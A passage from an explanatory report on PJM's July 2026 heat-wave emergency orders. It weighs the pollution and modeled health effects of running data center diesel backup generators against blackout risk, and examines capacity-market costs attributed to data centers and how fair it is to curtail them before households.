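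| July 2026 | EPA | Proposed dropping public participation for smaller pollution sources |

The EPA's May 2025 fact sheet, *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid*, sets conditions on the 50 hours. The local grid operator or utility must call for the generators, they must run to prevent a local line overload or voltage collapse, and the power must stay on site or support the local network. Virginia's rules do not let ordinary data centers use these hours.

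Virginia's January change covers planned outages when a data center gets 14 days' notice or less (National Law Review, *What Data Center Developers Need to Know*, 2025). The proposal drew 411 public comments (Virginia Department of Environmental Quality, *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages*, 2026). Tyler Demetriou of the Southern Environmental Law Center objected that any increase in the generators' running time would add to nearby pollution (Inside Climate News, *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*).

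According to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), the department now presumes that new data center generators need a catalyst for NOx and a filter for soot. The rule applies to applications received from July 1, 2026, the first full day of Wright's order, so it does not cover the thousands of generators that already had permits. Illinois also limited its requirement to new generators, the consulting firm ALL4 reported.

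The EPA's July proposal covers permits for "minor" sources of air pollution, which include most data centers. It would remove any requirement to involve the public in those permits, according to *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption "Deal" for Data Centers* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the change. The change would not make any generator dirtier, but neighbors would find it harder to object before a company installed one.

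### What did the order relax?

Without Wright's order, a Virginia data center that ran Tier 2 generators to prevent a blackout might have violated its permit, because its own grid power would still have been on. The order removed that obstacle. The EPA also decided that running generators under the 2026 orders counts as emergency operation, so those hours are unlimited under federal rules and don't count toward the 50 hours.

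This covers only generators that run under the orders. A data center that runs diesel generators for a demand-response program, as Digital Realty did on July 3, still has to follow the usual limits.

The order kept the usual monitoring and reporting duties, and the ordinary limits returned when it expired. But the Department of Energy did not tell PJM to call on cleaner generators first or to avoid sites next to schools. It also did not require anyone to warn nearby residents or test the air.

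Virginia DEQ once proposed letting data centers in Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties run their emergency generators as soon as PJM issued a maximum-generation alert, which normally comes a day ahead. Wright's order was stricter on timing, letting PJM use such generators only much later in an emergency.

### Who lives near the generators?

Data centers in Virginia have state permits for more than 8,000 diesel generators, and one-third of the sites are within 500 feet (about 150 meters) of homes or schools, Wittenberg and Storrow reported. At that distance, people can smell the exhaust.

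Other counts of the generators are higher. Williams Mullen put the number above 9,000 in June 2026, while BDCP counted more than 10,500 by the end of 2025. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* gives more than 13,000. The counts probably cover different dates and types of permit, and a generator with a permit may not have been installed yet. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter said that about 2,000 of some 10,000 generators were non-emergency units.

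The day before PJM issued its first warning, Elena Schlossberg joked about her fear of spending the Fourth of July breathing diesel fumes. Prince William County had 33 completed data centers at the time and 31 more on the way. In January, Bennett had raised a different worry, that data centers would run diesel generators around the clock as their main source of power. The order didn't allow that, but the worry is understandable among people who live beside dozens of data centers.

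One resident's account that week came from Lowell, Massachusetts, which is outside PJM and was not involved in the order. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Eileen Castle, 82, said she would not fill her swimming pool, once popular with local children, because of the data center behind her house. She complained of diesel fumes at unexpected times and worried about "what effects it has on the kids in the area." The state has designated her neighborhood as facing higher environmental and health risks.

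Jeff Markley, whose company runs the Lowell data center, replied that it had used the generators in an emergency only a handful of times. Otherwise, the company tests the generators one at a time, each for about five minutes a week. Castle and Markley could both be right, since a neighbor outdoors can notice even a short test.

### One gigawatt for three hours

If PJM had moved 1,000 MW of data centers onto diesel for three hours on July 2, about as long as its backup-generator warning lasted that evening, the generators would have produced 3 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). The Tier 2 standard for large engines allows 6.4 grams of NOx and hydrocarbons combined per kWh, most of it NOx. At that limit, the generators would have emitted about 19 tonnes of these pollutants.

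A separate estimate gives a similar answer. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that ten 2.5 MW diesel generators emit 12 tonnes of NOx when each runs for 100 hours. That is 4.8 grams per kWh, or about 14 tonnes for the example. Tier 4 generators would emit about 2 tonnes, based on the limit of 0.67 grams per kWh for the largest models.

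The table compares these totals with other sources of NOx. The last three rows are rough averages from annual figures.

| Source | Time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW of Tier 2 generators | 3 hours | 19 tonnes |
| 1,000 MW of Tier 4 generators | 3 hours | 2 tonnes |
| All sources in northern Virginia | 3 hours | 8 tonnes |
| A mid-sized coal plant | 1 day | 10 tonnes |
| Virginia's data center generators in 2023 | 1 day | 2 tonnes |

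For those three hours, the generators would emit more than twice as much NOx as everything else in northern Virginia normally does, including cars, trucks and airplanes. They would emit as much NOx as a mid-sized coal plant does in nearly two days. The regional figure is an average over day and night, so the difference would be smaller at rush hour.

The coal plant figure comes from the Sierra Club, which compared such a plant's emissions with the 4,200 tons of NOx a year that Amazon's permits allow in northern Virginia. But Virginia's data center generators emitted only about 7% of their permitted amounts in 2023, mostly during maintenance and testing.

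The accidental disconnection later in July suggests that PJM might have been able to move at least 4,000 MW to generators. If Tier 2 engines supplied all of that for three hours, they would emit about 77 tonnes, more than all sources in northern Virginia emit on an average day.

### What have health studies found?

The most detailed health estimates come from Han and colleagues, who used COBRA, an EPA computer model. The user enters the emissions from each county. COBRA estimates how far the pollution spreads and how much it raises fine-particle and ozone levels elsewhere, then uses earlier health research to predict illness and deaths. It also puts a dollar value on the harm.

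Han and colleagues assumed that Virginia's data center generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, and estimated that this pollution causes 13 to 19 deaths a year across the United States, about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms and $220 million to $300 million in health costs. If the generators emitted their full permitted amounts, the health costs would be $2.2 billion to $3 billion a year.

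Some of the harm occurs well away from the data centers. The estimated yearly cost per household is about $30 in Loudoun County, which has the most data centers, but $47 in Montgomery County, Maryland, and about $100 in Fairfax City.

These results allow a rough estimate for the one-gigawatt example. The 10% case emits about 1,180 tonnes of NOx a year, and the example's 19 tonnes is 1.6% of that. If harm rises in proportion to emissions, one evening would cause about 230 cases of asthma symptoms and 0.2 to 0.3 deaths, or about one death for every four such evenings. Running 4,000 MW on diesel would cause about one death an evening.

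The true effect could be worse on a hot, still evening, because COBRA uses yearly emissions and average conditions. It also gives results only for whole counties, so it can't show the effect on the street next to a data center. Han and colleagues describe their numbers as modeled estimates for whole populations and warn against using them to judge a particular site.

Other research has examined pollution near the sites, though not illness. Damian Pitt of Virginia Commonwealth University used state records to compare data centers with power plants. He told Inside Climate News that residents of some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers are already exposed to at least as much of their emissions as of those from Dominion's Possum Point power station. VCU News describes the generators as a threat to local air quality. But Pitt also found that data centers contribute a very small but growing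 share of the region's pollution, and that cars remain the largest source, News From The States reported.

State auditors at Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that the generators produced less than 4% of northern Virginia's NOx and no more than 0.1% of its fine particles, according to Virginia Mercury (2024). The auditors did not consider the generators a significant threat because they rarely run for long, WHRO (2024) reported, but warned that a prolonged regional outage could temporarily pollute the air. These findings are consistent with Pitt's, since generators that add little to regional pollution can still add a lot on a particular street.

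In 2026, the American Lung Association called data centers an emerging air pollution concern, and The Washington Post found in an analysis of permits that the generators could worsen respiratory problems, according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026). These warnings, too, describe possible harm rather than counting people who fell ill.

Scientists have directly measured pollution from at least one data center, but its power came from gas turbines. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to track emissions from the Colossus 2 site near Memphis, outside PJM. NOx emissions rose far above the level the site's permit implied while most of the turbines still lacked catalysts. This is good evidence that permits can understate emissions, but it doesn't show whether anyone got sick.

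No study seems to have compared asthma attacks or hospital visits near data centers before and after their diesel generators ran. Researchers would struggle to do such a study in Virginia without public records of generator use. Delegate John McAuliff's notification bill would also have required air monitoring nearby.

### Would a blackout be worse?

The Department of Energy answers the pollution complaint by saying that backup generators prevent blackouts, "thereby saving lives." Wright was more dismissive in December 2025, when he said, "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on," according to *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026). His July order included no estimate of how many deaths a blackout would cause.

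The August 2003 blackout offers a rough guide to how many deaths a power outage can cause in hot weather. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where some 8 million people lost power. If the average outage lasted about a day, that is about one death for every 2 million person-hours without power.

A shortage of 1,000 MW would leave about 333,000 homes, or roughly 830,000 people, without power at any moment. Over three hours, that is 2.5 million person-hours without power. At New York's rate, the outages would cause about one death, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 from running the generators.

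This probably overstates the danger of a short, orderly outage. Utilities would try to rotate the cuts, and most homes would not become dangerously hot within an hour, although someone who depends on a breathing machine could be in danger immediately. For one evening of short outages, the blackout and the generator exhaust might cause fairly similar numbers of deaths.

Wright's argument is much stronger if the shortage might cause an uncontrolled blackout. One like that in 2003 could cause dozens of deaths, far more than the model predicts from an evening of exhaust. But PJM might also use the generators only to rebuild its reserves, on an evening when nobody would have lost power anyway. Residents would then breathe the exhaust in return for a lower risk of a blackout.

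A blackout would also expose residents to fumes, because a data center's generators start automatically when it loses grid power. The utility Duke similarly argued to the EPA that rotating outages could cause every generator in an affected area to run. Without air conditioning, many residents would open their windows.

Operators such as Markley are right that the generators rarely run, which keeps the annual harm low. But routine tests are a poor guide to the effects of an emergency order. Markley tests each generator for five minutes a week, so a three-hour emergency run would equal about 36 weeks of tests for each one, and a grid operator would want hundreds of generators running at once.

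The generators can also run for much longer than three hours. One summer, a substation fire left some Loudoun County data centers on backup power for "several days," The BayNet reported. If grid operators start to rely on diesel every summer, the generators will also run more often. Supplying 4,000 MW from Tier 2 engines for three hours on each of ten evenings would emit about 770 tonnes of NOx, nearly as much as all of Virginia's data center generators emitted in 2023.

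## Who pays for the shortage and for the remedy?

Running data centers on their own generators for an evening would cost PJM's customers a few cents each. On July 2 and 3 it cost them nothing, because PJM never told the data centers to do it. The shortage itself is expensive. In its latest auction, PJM agreed to buy a year of future supply for $16.4 billion, and its independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centers. Households pay part of this bill whether or not PJM ever tells data centers to use their generators.

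### If PJM had used the generators

Clause G of the July 3 order directs everyone affected to file any necessary changes to their rates or market rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It also states that "Rate recovery is available," citing section 202(c). Under that section, the parties first try to agree on payment. If they can't, FERC can set terms it finds just and reasonable, including who reimburses whom. A data center that had burned diesel on PJM's instruction could therefore have asked to be reimbursed, but the Department of Energy did not set an amount or decide who would pay.

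Under Clause I, these generators cannot count as capacity resources, so their owners could seek the cost of running them for one evening but not the much larger payment for a year on standby.

No data center appears to have claimed payment under PJM's 2026 orders, and there was nothing to claim in January, May or July. PJM repeated the sentence about rate recovery in its January notice to large users but did not explain how to apply. No claim seems to have become public in Florida either, although operators there did use backup generators in February.

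If someone did make a claim, customers across the region would probably pay. In 2025 the department ordered the Eddystone power plant near Philadelphia to stay open past its retirement date, and FERC let PJM spread the cost over its whole region. Spreading the cost of backup generators that way might be more disputed. If PJM had switched only data centers in Dominion's zone to backup generators, to relieve the lines into Virginia, customers in Illinois could reasonably have objected to paying.

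The fuel cost would be small. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, which costs $350 at an assumed price of $5 a gallon. Moving 4,000 megawatts of data centers to diesel generators for three hours would use about $4.2 million of fuel, or 6 cents for each of PJM's 67 million customers.

### What demand response pays

As Baker explained to PJM's members, customers in demand response hold a capacity commitment. They earn money for it even in a year when PJM never calls on them.

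For the year that began in June 2026, the capacity price is $329.17 per megawatt per day. PJM credits demand response with about 69% of the promised cut for that year. A data center that promised to cut 100 MW would therefore earn about $8.3 million, minus whatever the company that signed it up keeps. Across the region, customers are paying roughly $660 million that year for demand response, including the cuts PJM called for on July 2 and 3.

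A data center with a suitable permit would therefore do far better by joining demand response than by waiting for an emergency order. But PJM could then penalize it for failing to deliver the cuts it promised. Under the order, the data center has to run its generators even though it never agreed to, and any reimbursement comes later.

### How PJM buys future supply

The capacity market pays for power plants to exist and be ready. Customers pay separately for the electricity the plants produce. The auction works like this:

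1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, which runs from June through May, and adds a reserve.
2. It estimates how much of each plant's capacity it can count on in an emergency, and sets its purchase target on the same basis.
3. Plant owners and demand-response companies offer capacity at a price.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Everyone it accepts gets the same price, including owners who had offered for much less.
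5. PJM charges the companies that supply customers, mainly according to those customers' share of peak demand, and the companies pass the cost on.

PJM held its latest auction, for the year starting in June 2028, two weeks after Wright's first July order. The price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt per day, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Four auctions earlier, the price was $28.92 and the total cost was $2.2 billion. Even at the capped 2028 price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target, with a reserve of 14.4% in the auction instead of 20%. PJM said the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean it will be unable to serve everyone, only that it would have to run the grid with a thinner margin.

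New plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 MW, even though high prices are supposed to attract new supply. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this partly to investors' uncertainty about how many data centers will be built and to PJM's habit of reconsidering the market's rules.

Customers would have paid far more without the cap, which PJM agreed on with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion over the two previous auctions, Utility Dive reported. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the total was $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual result, for only 77 MW of additional supply.

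That may not be as bad a bargain as it looks, because the simulation used the offers that owners had actually made. PJM warned that a price cap can reduce investment, and both versions would leave out any plant that nobody built because of the cap.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers?

The $6.3 billion estimate comes from the July 27 *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. According to its annual report (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), the company recalculates an auction's result after removing existing and forecast data centers from PJM's demand forecast. The difference between the actual and recalculated results is the cost it attributes to data centers.

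| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Attributed to data centers | Data centers in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 21,470 MW |

The data center costs add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the four-year total. The $6.5 billion for 2027 is what remains after subtracting the other three years.

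Data centers can account for such a large share because everyone pays the same price. If a few thousand extra megawatts of demand push the price from $200 to $325 per megawatt per day, every existing customer pays the extra $125 too.

News reports have presented the monitor's estimates in confusing ways. Carrier Management (2026) reported that data centers had increased supply costs by "more than 60%," while other outlets gave their share of the cost as 38%. Both percentages describe the same $6.3 billion, which is 38% of the actual cost and 62% of the $10.1 billion it would have been without data centers. FactSet's *Heat wave drives near record load in PJM* (2026) attributes 63% of the rise in the capacity price since 2024 to data centers, but 63% appears to be their share of the total cost for 2025 alone.

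Data centers' share of the cost fell from 63% to 38% while their forecast load nearly tripled, but that doesn't mean they matter less. Since 2026 the price cap has limited how much they can add to the actual cost, and a price floor of about $175 has probably raised the monitor's estimate of the cost without them. That estimate is about $8.8 billion for 2026, close to what the same supply would have cost at the floor price.

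The $6.3 billion also overstates how much data centers would add to other customers' costs, because data centers pay capacity charges too. If all 21,470 MW came online, data centers would pay about $2.4 billion at the 2028 price, and everyone else would pay roughly $3.9 billion more than in a grid without them. If only half came online, data centers would pay $1.2 billion and everyone else's extra cost would rise to about $5.1 billion.

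That second possibility is realistic because 21,470 MW is more than twice what PJM's data centers were probably drawing in July 2026. RTO Insider published an argument that counting data centers that may never be built could already have cost consumers billions of dollars. The monitor estimated that forecast data centers alone had more than doubled the cost of the 2025 auction year.

Utilities have since cut their demand forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it may need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the new forecasts are right, most of the shortage in the July auction came from expected demand from data centers that won't be operating in 2028.

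### Is PJM's own model to blame?

The most detailed objection to blaming data centers comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry and sells data about it. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame the design of PJM's auction and the way PJM models supply and demand. They spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

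In the July auction, gas plants offered 5,550 MW more than in the previous auction, largely because PJM changed how much of each plant's capacity it counts and because some plants returned to the auction or changed fuel category. Hardly any of the increase came from new construction. A similar accounting change also raised the amount PJM had to buy, so the increase eased the shortage by much less than 5,550 MW.

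Both estimates could be correct, because they measure the effects of different changes. Monitoring Analytics calculates the savings if the data centers were removed under PJM's existing rules. Boswall and colleagues leave the data centers in place and calculate the savings from correcting what they consider errors. When supply is tight, either change could save billions, and it would be a mistake to add the two savings together.

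Monitoring Analytics says that data centers did not cause all of the increase. But FactSet reports that PJM expects its peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with about 30 GW from data centers. A better model might have made the shortage cheaper, but PJM would still have to find supply for the data centers.

### One household's share

A customer's capacity charge is the rate for the area multiplied by the customer's contribution to peak demand, as the power company NRG (2025) explains. Suppose a home contributes 3 kW, or 0.003 MW. PJM multiplies peak demand by 0.9401 to get the amount of capacity it has to buy, so at the latest price the home's yearly share is:

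0.003 × 0.9401 × $325 × 365 = about $335

That is $28 a month. At the 2024 price of $28.92, the same calculation gives $30 for the whole year. The price for 2028 is close to today's, so Utility Dive expects little change in bills when the new charge takes effect. In the same article, Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy estimates that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly charge will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

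At 38%, the data centers' share of the household's $335 is about $128 a year. That falls to about $93 after allowing for what data centers would pay themselves.

A different calculation gives a similar result. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) of August 19 attributes to data centers $10.48, or 9%, of the $116.53 wholesale cost of each MWh in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, a home that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 a year. The $10.48 covers only data centers' effect on capacity charges, not any effect on electricity and transmission prices, as Utility Dive pointed out.

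These are rough figures for a home that pays the full auction price. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield their customers from that price, and PJM cautions that the $16.4 billion is not the total that customers will pay.

### Who paid the heat-wave prices?

Electricity became expensive during the heat wave. FactSet puts the average price from July 1 to 3 at $348 per MWh across PJM and $467 in Dominion's zone. The hourly price peaked at $1,870 across the region and at more than $2,120 in Dominion's zone. *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), by the energy research foundation EPRINC, also reports prices above $2,000.

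The price at any location is normally the cost of supplying one more MWh there. When a line is at its limit and no power plant can relieve it, PJM can let the flow exceed the limit and add a penalty to the price. The default penalty is $2,000 per MWh. It probably contributed to the price peaks around Virginia, where lines were overloaded on July 2. Monitoring Analytics objects that PJM often triggers the penalty by lowering a line's limit in its software, typically by 5%, and considers about 94% of those cases incorrect. The penalty was the largest cause of the rise in electricity prices in the first half of 2026.

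Few customers paid $2,000 directly. Utilities and other suppliers buy most of their electricity a day ahead and pay the real-time price only on the difference between that amount and what their customers use. For July, Monitoring Analytics lists $92.82 per MWh for day-ahead purchases and $1.88 for those differences.

Buying ahead only partly protected suppliers. The highest day-ahead price for July 2 at the Western Hub, a major trading point in PJM, was $1,222.75, according to Yes Energy's *PJM is about to set an all time record* (2026). It was $450.37 on one of the hottest days of 2025. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) gives an average price of $102 for all of July, compared with $59 a year earlier. The region's total wholesale bill for the month rose from $7.95 billion to $10.19 billion, even though customers used slightly less electricity.

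Most households pay a fixed rate, so they would not have noticed the high price on the day. An air-conditioned home using 3 kW would pay $6 an hour at $2,000 per MWh, but only if the customer had chosen hourly pricing. Other customers may pay later, when regulators let utilities recover their costs or when suppliers set prices for new contracts.

### Would a data center save money by leaving the grid?

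A 100 MW data center that runs on diesel generators instead of the grid for three hours avoids buying 300 MWh. Whether it saves money depends mostly on its electricity contract. The table uses the same assumed diesel cost of $350 per MWh, or $105,000 in total, and a hypothetical fixed electricity price of $80 per MWh.

| Price the data center pays | Grid power avoided | Result after buying diesel |
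|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (a peak hour) | $600,000 | Saves $495,000 |
| $467 (Dominion's three-day average) | $140,000 | Saves $35,000 |
| $80 (fixed contract) | $24,000 | Loses $81,000 |

The $600,000 assumes that the price stays at $2,000 for all three hours, close to the worst that happened. Even at lower prices, a data center on hourly pricing would have had a good reason to leave the grid at the peak without an order, if its permits allowed it. Avoiding the high price would already reward it for leaving, so reimbursing its fuel as well would reward it twice.

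The data center with a fixed contract has a better claim to compensation, since it loses money by running on diesel. But its supplier gains, because it can avoid buying those 300 MWh or sell them at the high price. It would be fairer for the supplier to pay for the diesel than for households across 13 states. Wright's order allows FERC to decide this but does not require it.

A data center can save much more on its capacity charge, which depends on its contribution to peak demand. Utilities generally base a large customer's contribution on its use during a few of the previous summer's busiest hours. At the 2028 price, a 100 MW contribution costs about $11 million a year. NRG sells businesses a service to help them reduce their contribution. Federal rules stop companies from running emergency diesel generators just to save money, but a company could use a battery. Other customers would pay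 for part of the savings, because PJM would already have bought the capacity and would still need to collect the cost.

### Making data centers pay more

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep that promise in PJM under the current rules. A company can pay its own charges in full and still raise the auction price for everyone else.

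Bowring proposes taking new data centers out of the main auction. They would arrange their own generation, or PJM would buy capacity for them in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Under the design Monitoring Analytics (2026) published in May, the only data centers included in the main auctions for 2028 and 2029 would be those already running on June 1, 2026. Households would then no longer pay for data centers that are forecast but not yet built.

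PJM kept the forecast data centers in its July auction anyway. In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay the next auction, planned for December, until it removes those data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

Federal regulators have accepted a similar principle in a narrower case. In a December 2025 ruling on large users that connect beside a power plant, FERC found that PJM's rules failed to charge costs to the companies that cause and benefit from them, according to Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*.

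States have more control over the cost of local lines and power plants. Alexander reported that Virginia agreed in 2026 to a special tax on data centers to help pay for electricity infrastructure and ease pressure on household bills. The tax could help cover the cost of new lines, but it would not lower PJM's capacity price unless it also led companies to build fewer data centers or use less power at the peak.

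Virginia's utility regulator had already approved a separate rate class for Dominion's largest customers in November 2025. From January 2027, new customers of 25 MW or more must commit for 14 years. They will pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a data center closes early or never grows to its planned size.

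Ohio regulators approved similar terms for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025, with an 85% minimum for up to 12 years. The utility's list of proposed data centers then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Such rates can lower capacity costs indirectly, because companies are less likely to request power they don't expect to use, which leaves fewer doubtful projects in PJM's forecast.

### Can large users lower everyone's rates?

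The industry's best economic argument is that a large new customer helps pay for a grid that already exists. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million MWh, so it has to collect $100 per MWh to cover them. If a data center buys another 1 million MWh and the utility can serve it with its existing lines and plants, that charge falls to about $91. If the utility must spend an extra $200 million a year to serve the data center, it rises to about $109. In this example, other customers gain only if the extra cost stays below $100 million a year.

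Data centers are good customers in one respect, because they use power around the clock. A home that draws 3 kW at the peak may average little more than 1 kW over the year, while a data center with the same peak uses nearly 3 kW all the time. The data center therefore buys more than twice as much electricity as the home for each kilowatt of power lines and plants needed at the peak.

There is evidence that growth in electricity use can lower rates. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle reported in 2025 that US states where use grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of that growth presumably came where utilities still had spare capacity.

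PJM has little spare capacity. In the first seven months of 2026, its transmission charges were 8% higher than a year earlier, while electricity use grew by less than 2%, so the transmission cost per MWh rose by 6%. In the capacity market, as long as supply is short, extra demand raises the price of every megawatt that existing customers need.

Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers were covering their share of costs under the rates then in force, but they expected the new power plants and lines needed for further growth to raise costs for everyone. They estimated that a typical Dominion household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, not counting inflation.

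## Is it fair to keep data centers on the grid until the last step?

It would be fairer if data centers paused flexible computing or switched to batteries before anyone asked households to save electricity. Making data centers burn diesel that early is harder to defend, because many of the same households would breathe the exhaust for hours. In 2026 PJM tried to make new data centers cut back sooner, but federal regulators rejected the plan. It would not have covered any data center that was running on July 2.

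350.org and other critics called the arrangement unfair without setting out their reasoning in full. The best argument for their view goes like this:

1. Keeping cool in extreme heat is a vital need.
2. Much of the work in data centers can wait a few hours.
3. When electricity is scarce, vital needs should come first.
4. Data centers can make their own electricity, and most homes can't.
5. Data centers should therefore leave the grid before anyone asks households to use less.

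PJM would move data centers to their generators before utilities cut off any home. The disagreement is about the hours before that switch, when PJM is calling on demand response and may be asking the public to save power.

### Air conditioning and public appeals

Air conditioning saves lives. In a 2016 paper, the economist Alan Barreca and colleagues estimated that the number of deaths caused by a day averaging above 80 degrees in the United States fell by about 75% over the 20th century. They attributed essentially all of the decline to home air conditioning.

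That is a strong reason not to cut off a home's power in a heat wave, but a weaker reason not to ask households to use less. Utilities typically ask people to set the thermostat a few degrees higher and run the dryer later. Most healthy adults can do both safely, and anyone who can't is free to ignore the request.

Still, saying that the appeals are voluntary doesn't fully answer the criticism. An anxious 80-year-old may take a message from the power company as an instruction. Appeals also rely on the most conscientious people, while neighbors who ignore them get the same protection from blackouts.

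Critics could put more emphasis on the fact that households aren't paid for these savings, while businesses are paid for theirs through demand response. Few households take part in those programs. About 7.8 GW of demand response won commitments in the auction for 2027, according to FERC, and in the most recent estimate, only 3.4% of PJM's demand response came from retail or residential programs. At this year's capacity price, a home that promised to cut half a kilowatt would earn about $40 a year, before the company that signed it up took a share. Paying households for cuts they choose to make would answer part of the complaint without changing when data centers are taken off the grid.

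### How essential are data centers?

Kenney's BGR article called data centers "largely unnecessary services." The industry's supporters can point to October 20, 2025, when a fault in Amazon's cloud computing systems in northern Virginia disrupted banks, airlines and payment apps for much of the day. The fault also disrupted less essential services, including Snapchat and the video game Fortnite.

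Both sides can cite that example, because the same cloud systems do vital and trivial work. One building may hold a hospital's records, a bank's payment system and a game. A data center landlord may not know what its tenants' machines are doing, and PJM knows even less. It would be hard to sort whole data centers into essential and inessential, especially during an emergency.

Critics can accept that the work is important and still want data centers to leave the grid, because the computers can run on the sites' own generators. If the generators start, the hospital's records stay available. Serving hospitals is therefore a strong argument against cutting off a site's power completely, but a much weaker one against switching it to its own power. It does justify exempting a site whose generators are unreliable and whose customers can't move their work elsewhere.

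The 25% cut in Emerald AI's Phoenix test suggests that only some computing can wait. A sensible rule would require a data center to reduce its grid use by a set amount and let its managers decide how.

### Does paying for firm service settle it?

Data centers generally pay for firm (uninterrupted) service, as households do, so their owners could reasonably object to being among the first to lose power.

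In December 2025, FERC created new kinds of service for data centers that connect beside a power plant. Commissioner David Rosner explained at the time that if such a data center chooses non-firm service, PJM doesn't plan extra transmission or buy capacity for it, and the data center accepts the risk of curtailment. By the same logic, a data center that pays for firm service has a claim to the capacity PJM buys for it.

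Critics have two good replies. Utilities already put hospitals and police stations ahead of other paying customers, so payment has never been the only basis for deciding who keeps power. And PJM can't honor every promise of firm service if it keeps adding customers faster than supply, as the shortfalls in its last two auctions suggest. The second reply applies less to July 2, 2026, since the first auction to fall short was the one for 2027.

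The payment objection is a better argument for compensating data centers than for keeping them on the grid. A data center that switches to its generators still has electricity, so its main loss is the cost of fuel.

### What earlier switching would do to the air

Most homes have no backup power, and many renters couldn't install a generator even if they could afford one. So critics are right that data centers have an option most households lack. But data centers' backup power usually comes from diesel generators, and people living nearby breathe the exhaust.

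The table applies the earlier estimates for Tier 2 generators to July 2. It assumes 4,000 MW of data centers switch to diesel at the time shown. In the first two rows, they stay on diesel until 9 p.m., when PJM ended EEA 2. In the third, they stay on it until 8:20 p.m., when PJM withdrew its backup-generator warning.

| When data centers switch | Hours on diesel | NOx and hydrocarbons | Modeled deaths |
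|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first demand response, 11:30 a.m. | 9.5 | 243 tonnes | 2.5 to 3.8 |
| Before a public appeal, 5:00 p.m. | 4 | 102 tonnes | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| At PJM's warning, 5:32 p.m. | 2.8 | 72 tonnes | 0.7 to 1.1 |

These figures are rough, and PJM might not have needed all 4,000 MW the whole time. Even so, sparing households a request to adjust their thermostats would have meant hours of additional exhaust, and probably more harm to health than the request itself.

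A critic can reply that this argument counts against diesel generators, not against cutting data centers earlier. If the generators met the cleaner Tier 4 standard, the 102 tonnes would fall to about 11. Switching to batteries or pausing computing would add no local air pollution. A rule could cut data centers earlier only where they can reduce their grid use in these cleaner ways, and the order of cuts would then depend partly on the equipment at each site.

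### PJM's plan for new data centers

PJM had begun work on a different order of cuts before the heat wave. In a decision letter quoted by WCCS Radio, its board found it reasonable for some data centers to use their generators or reduce demand "to prevent a larger scale outage for residential and other consumers." On April 8 PJM opened a fast-track process on a proposal called "connect and manage," which would let new data centers connect before there was enough supply for them. PJM would then cut their use in a shortage.

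PJM's staff initially wanted compulsory cuts. Late in the process, they replaced the cuts with a registry of large loads that states and utilities could use to design their own rules, according to Advanced Energy United's *PJM Bulletin*, a newsletter from a clean energy trade group. The board revived the compulsory approach on July 27 under a new name, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. In its summary of the decision, PJM (2026) cited the growing shortfall in its auctions and projections of up to 70 GW of additional large load by 2038.

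PJM's August 13 filing at FERC (PJM, 2026) covered new large loads entering service after June 1, 2027. A data center would count if its peak demand reached 50 MW at a single site. It could avoid the interim service by building enough new capacity, contracting with someone else to build it, or getting an allocation from a one-time capacity purchase that PJM was planning. A 200 MW data center that brought 150 MW of new capacity would have only 50 MW exposed to cuts.

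In a shortage, the interim service would work like this:

1. PJM runs the available power plants, uses customers' price-based reductions and cuts certain exports to other grids.
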